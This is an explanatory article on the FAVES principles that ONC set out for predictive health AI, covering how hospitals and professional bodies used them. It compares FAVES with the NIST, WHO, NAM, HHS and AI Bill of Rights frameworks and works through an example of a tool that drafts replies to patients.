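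In September 2025, Chang and colleagues published an ONC data brief on how hospitals evaluate predictive AI that didn't mention FAVES, although the term would have fit well. They referred readers to ONC's guides on the safety of health records and to a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Jordan Everson, a coauthor, had helped explain FAVES for ONC in 2023, and Jeffery Smith, who had described the acronym's origin, advised on the brief. The omission could be a coincidence, and it doesn't show that anyone told staff to drop the term.

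HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, dated September 30, 2025, and released that December, does not use FAVES either. HHS said in its announcement (2025) that the strategy mainly concerned the department's internal operations. The strategy requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, independent review and continued monitoring, and HHS says it has modeled its internal guidance on the NIST framework. Some of the strategy's language is similar to FAVES. HHS wants AI use to be "secure and appropriate" and suggests measuring success partly by health outcomes, such as fewer deaths from sepsis. But none of the strategy's five pillars is about fairness between groups of patients.

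The strategy uses the acronym FAIR for data that are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. This is unrelated to "fair" in FAVES, which concerns bias.

### Use by professional bodies and hospitals

The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), which represents people who manage medical records, promoted FAVES soon after the final HTI-1 rule came out. In *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* (2024), AHIMA said organizations could use the source attributes to judge whether a predictive tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. It called this a "methodology" that ONC recommended using when possible.

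FAVES consists of five definitions without measures or thresholds, so "methodology" is too strong a word for it. A hospital following AHIMA's advice would have had to choose the measures and thresholds itself, and decide what to do if a tool was valid but unfair.

The clearest use of FAVES in published research is a January 2025 study by Nong and colleagues. They begin by saying that hospitals need effective evaluation to ensure that models meet the five criteria. The study's survey answers, from 2,425 hospitals, covered tests for accuracy and bias, which correspond roughly to "valid" and "fair", but not whether the models were appropriate, effective or safe. Nong and colleagues also called for "tools to assess FAVES principles", nearly two years after ONC published the definitions.

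Nong and colleagues' best-known result is that only 44% of hospitals using models had tested them for bias, but this figure seems to leave out hospitals that tested only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues used the same 2023 survey and found that 44% had tested most or all of their models, while 73% had tested at least a few. The lower figure is still worrying, because a hospital that tests one model out of ten doesn't learn whether the other nine are biased.

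No hospital appears to have published an evaluation of a particular tool against all five FAVES criteria in 2025 or 2026. Some organizations have developed their own tests instead. Stanford Health Care uses one called FURM, for "fair, useful, and reliable" models, according to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care*. Stanford did not sign the original pledge, although VentureBeat mistakenly printed "Stanford Health" for Sanford Health. Ballard's *An "EASIER" Framework for Evaluating AI Tools*, published in a journal for family doctors in September 2026, offers another acronym.

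Runquist wrote *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) for hospital leaders a month after ONC finalized the repeal of the model card requirements. The article includes sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it. It draws on guidance from NIST and the Coalition for Health AI, and on the 2018 work by Rajkomar and colleagues that ONC had cited for its definition of "fair". It does not list FAVES among the frameworks it is based on.

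## How FAVES compares with other lists of principles

Health care already had several lists of principles for AI when ONC proposed its rule in April 2023. The proposed rule cited three of the five compared here: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the World Health Organization's (WHO) principles for health AI. The other two are an earlier HHS playbook and a code of conduct that the National Academy of Medicine (NAM) published two years after the proposed rule.

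### Who wrote the other lists

Before ONC wrote FAVES, HHS published its *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* (2021), which set out six principles for the department's own AI projects. Its main readers were therefore officials rather than software companies. The playbook gave broad guidance and did not create a formal policy or standard, according to GovCIO Media's *HHS Releases Trustworthy AI Playbook, Website*. It is unclear how much HHS staff still use it, because the department's 2025 AI strategy relies on the NIST framework. Outside government, a committee at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) must review any pilot of AI in the health system, using the playbook's six principles.

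The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in October 2022. It is addressed to the public and describes protections people should have when automated systems affect their rights or their access to services such as health care. The Blueprint was never binding, and it lost White House support when Biden left office.

NIST wrote its framework, released in January 2023, for organizations in any industry that build or use AI. The framework is voluntary, as *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out. It remains in place, but NIST's *Measure* page says an update is under way. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, so the part on fairness may change.

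WHO published its six principles in June 2021 for governments, developers and health care providers worldwide. They remain in place, and in 2024 WHO applied them to generative AI.

NAM, a nonprofit that advises on health policy, published the newest list in May 2025. Its code has ten principles and six commitments, and it covers almost everyone involved with health AI, including patients and insurers. In *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), NAM calls the code a "touchstone" for checking whether an organization's own rules are complete, and does not expect organizations to adopt it wholesale. Most people who commented on a 2024 draft found it clear and relevant, but only about half thought it was enough to focus attention and action on the issues. In July 2025, AAMI (2025), an association for medical instrumentation, announced that it would use the code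 in its work on AI in medical devices.

### The lists side by side

The table matches each FAVES word, and five ideas that FAVES does not name, with the closest principle in each list. A dash means that none of the list's principles names the idea, although the full document may discuss it. The wording of NIST's principles follows *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), and WHO's follows *AI principles proposed by select organizations*.

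| Idea | Blueprint (2022) | NIST (2023) | HHS playbook (2021) | WHO (2021) | NAM (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Algorithmic discrimination protections | Fair with harmful bias managed | Fair/impartial | Inclusiveness and equity | Equitable |
| Appropriate | — | — | — | Partly, under "responsive" | — |
| Valid | — | Valid and reliable | Robust/reliable | — | — |
| Effective | Safe and effective systems | — | — | Partly, under "well-being" | Effective |
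| Safe | Safe and effective systems | Safe | Safe/secure | Human well-being and safety | Safe |
| Transparency | Notice and explanation | Accountable and transparent | Transparent/explainable | Transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Transparent |
| Explanation | Notice and explanation | Explainable and interpretable | Transparent/explainable | Transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Partly, under "transparent" |
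| Accountability | — | Accountable and transparent | Responsible/accountable | Responsibility and accountability | Accountable |
| Human fallback | Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | — | — | Partly, under "human autonomy" | — |
| Privacy | Data privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Partly, under "human autonomy" | Secure |

All five lists include fairness and safety. "Appropriate" is the most distinctive FAVES word, since none of the other lists uses it as a heading. "Effective" is less unusual, because the Blueprint and NAM's code both name it.

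Similar terms can have different meanings in different lists. NIST defines validity in relation to a system's intended use, whereas ONC asks whether a tool accurately estimates its "targeted values". The algorithm that predicted cost might pass ONC's test but would fail NIST's, because health systems used it to find patients who needed extra care.

The definition of "effective" also varies. The National Academy of Medicine (NAM) requires an effective application to be "proven to achieve the intended improvement in personal health and the human condition". ONC requires "meaningful benefit" but does not say who must benefit. Software that saves doctors an hour a day without changing patients' health could count as effective under ONC's definition, but probably not under NAM's.

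NAM's idea of equity is also broader than ONC's idea of fairness. It includes access to the benefits of AI, and the academy recommends incentives and support for organizations with few resources. If a sepsis model worked equally well for every group but only rich hospitals could afford it, it could be fair in ONC's sense and still add to inequality.

### Footnote 125 and the AI Bill of Rights

In footnote 125 of its proposed rule, ONC said that FAVES "aligns with the five principles" of the Blueprint. The Blueprint has only five principles, but in the next sentence ONC described two of them as "additional" and outside the scope of the certification criterion. These are notice and explanation, and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. ONC's claim can therefore hold for at most three principles.

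It holds well for two. The Blueprint's "safe and effective systems" covers two FAVES words, and its protections against algorithmic discrimination correspond to "fair".

FAVES covers only part of the Blueprint's data privacy principle. ONC's definition of "safe" covers privacy risks, such as a leak of patients' records. Under the Blueprint, people should also have a say in how others use their data. A developer could train a model on the records of patients who never agreed to it, keep those records secure, and arguably still meet all five FAVES definitions.

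ONC left out the other two principles because it saw them as concerning how users put health software into practice. This reasoning makes sense for human alternatives, since a record system cannot supply a nurse for a patient who would rather talk to a person, and ONC's certification rules apply to software, not to hospital staffing.

The reason is weaker for explanation, because a developer decides whether its software shows which factors raised a patient's risk score, and ONC could have required such a display for certification. HTI-1 required developers to analyze how intelligible their tools were, but the disclosures it required about each tool went to hospital staff. The Blueprint, by contrast, says the person affected should know an automated system is in use and understand how it contributed to the outcome.

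The White House pledge later covered part of this gap with a promise to give notice of unreviewed AI content. The promise fits ONC's view that hospitals were responsible for giving notice, although the drafters listed it separately from FAVES.

### Why FAVES leaves out transparency and accountability

FAVES describes a tool. Jeffery Smith of ONC called it "our quality framework for predictive algorithms in healthcare", as Miliard reported. Most of the other lists also describe how people should behave. NIST's framework asks organizations to do four things, which *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) summarizes:

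- **Govern:** manage AI risks throughout the organization.
- **Map:** identify how people will use a system and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** collect evidence about those risks.
- **Manage:** act on them.

NIST also advises developers and users to safely stop work on a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, until they can manage those risks. Under FAVES, the same system would not be "safe", but the definition doesn't specify what to do next, so the hospital would have to decide.

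ONC used FAVES to explain the purpose of HTI-1, but the list it used to regulate developers' conduct was much closer to NIST's. Under the rule's risk management duty, developers had to analyze eight characteristics, and ONC described the risk categories it had proposed as "closely tied" to NIST's framework.

Accountability is hard to express as a quality of software, because only people and organizations can answer for a mistake. Transparency could more plausibly be called a quality of software, but ONC saw it as the way to find out whether a tool had the five FAVES qualities. Slides in ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) call FAVES "an Intended Policy Outcome" and say the proposals would promote the transparency that a market in high-quality models needs. On this view, a secret model could have all five qualities, but nobody outside the company that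 made it could tell.

There is a good argument for keeping transparency separate from the qualities an AI tool is judged on. Patients benefit from a model that works, and a model that nobody can explain may outperform a simple one that everybody understands. If transparency counted as one of those qualities, a mediocre tool could make up for poor results with thorough documentation.

But the separation left FAVES dependent on the disclosure rule. NIST, WHO, NAM and the HHS playbook treat openness as something to expect from an AI system or its makers, so they give a hospital a stated reason to reject a vendor that refuses to share its test results. A hospital that relies on FAVES has to work out for itself that it needs those results to judge the five qualities. This mattered less while HTI-1 required disclosure.

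### What "appropriate" and "effective" add

General lists must apply to hiring software and face recognition as well as medicine, which may explain why they include less about fit and benefit. NIST covers the setting in which people use a system mostly under "map", not in its list of characteristics. The HHS playbook's principles mention neither fit nor benefit. UCSF's *Short summary of Trustworthy AI Principles* (2024) is closest to FAVES under "fair", which calls for checking a system's inputs and outputs across subpopulations.

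Medicine has a stronger tradition of asking whether something works, and for whom. Doctors don't assume that a drug tested on adults suits children, or that a drug that lowers blood pressure prevents strokes. Under the FAVES principles "appropriate" and "effective", software is treated with the same caution.

### An example: drafting replies to patients

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic that she has felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure drug. A generative AI tool drafts a reply, and a nurse edits it or sends it unchanged.

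FAVES focuses on the draft and its effects. To check fairness, the clinic could compare drafts for patients who write fluent English with drafts for those who don't. The tool might be appropriate for questions about refills but not for a new symptom like this one. Validity is hard to assess because many different replies would be acceptable. Clinicians could grade a sample of drafts for errors, but the clinic would have to decide what counts as an error. To show that the tool is effective, the clinic would need evidence that patients get better or faster answers, or that nurses save time. Safety depends partly on how often a busy nurse would miss a dangerous mistake.

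NIST's characteristics overlap with the FAVES principles but also cover the system and people around the draft. To assess reliability, the clinic would check whether the tool gives the same advice when two patients describe the same symptom. For security, it would consider whether someone could manipulate the model by hiding instructions in a message. For accountability, it must decide whether the nurse, the clinic or the vendor answers for a bad reply.

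Transparency matters most to the patient, who may believe her nurse wrote every word. According to NIST, transparency concerns how much information is available to people who interact with a system "regardless of whether they are even aware that they are doing so", as quoted in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023).

The two lists can lead to opposite conclusions. If the drafts are accurate, suit the patients and save time, the tool could satisfy FAVES even if the clinic never tells anyone about it, which would be a failing under NIST's framework. Another clinic might tell every patient, name a responsible manager and test the tool for security, but find that nurses spend as long correcting drafts as they used to spend writing replies. That tool could have all seven of NIST's characteristics, but it would not be effective in ONC's sense unless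 it helped patients in some other way. None of the seven characteristics requires proof of benefit, although a careful user of the whole framework might notice the problem because its "map" function includes considering expected benefits.

### Criticism of the words

Critics have written far more about HTI-1 than about the choice of the five words. Brookings' *How ONC can strengthen its HTI-1 rule* (2024) argues that the rule may not do enough about bias. It recommends auditing how explainable and transparent algorithms are, and checking their performance and fairness after hospitals start using them. FAVES does not include explainability, so the article also indirectly criticizes the list.

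The closest thing to a reply came from ONC's staff, who argued before the article appeared that the five words, and the related ones their acronym left out, all describe aspects of a trustworthy or "high quality" algorithm. "Reliable" does fit reasonably well under "valid", and "secure" under "safe", but the argument doesn't cover accountability or human fallback, which are not aspects of an algorithm.

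UC San Diego Health, one of the pledge's original signatories, uses FAVES alongside a fuller list of its own. In *Our Principles*, it says it "proudly supports" the framework, but its own principles include "Safe and Private" and "Transparent and Accountable". It also says AI should improve health outcomes while "being mindful of human autonomy".
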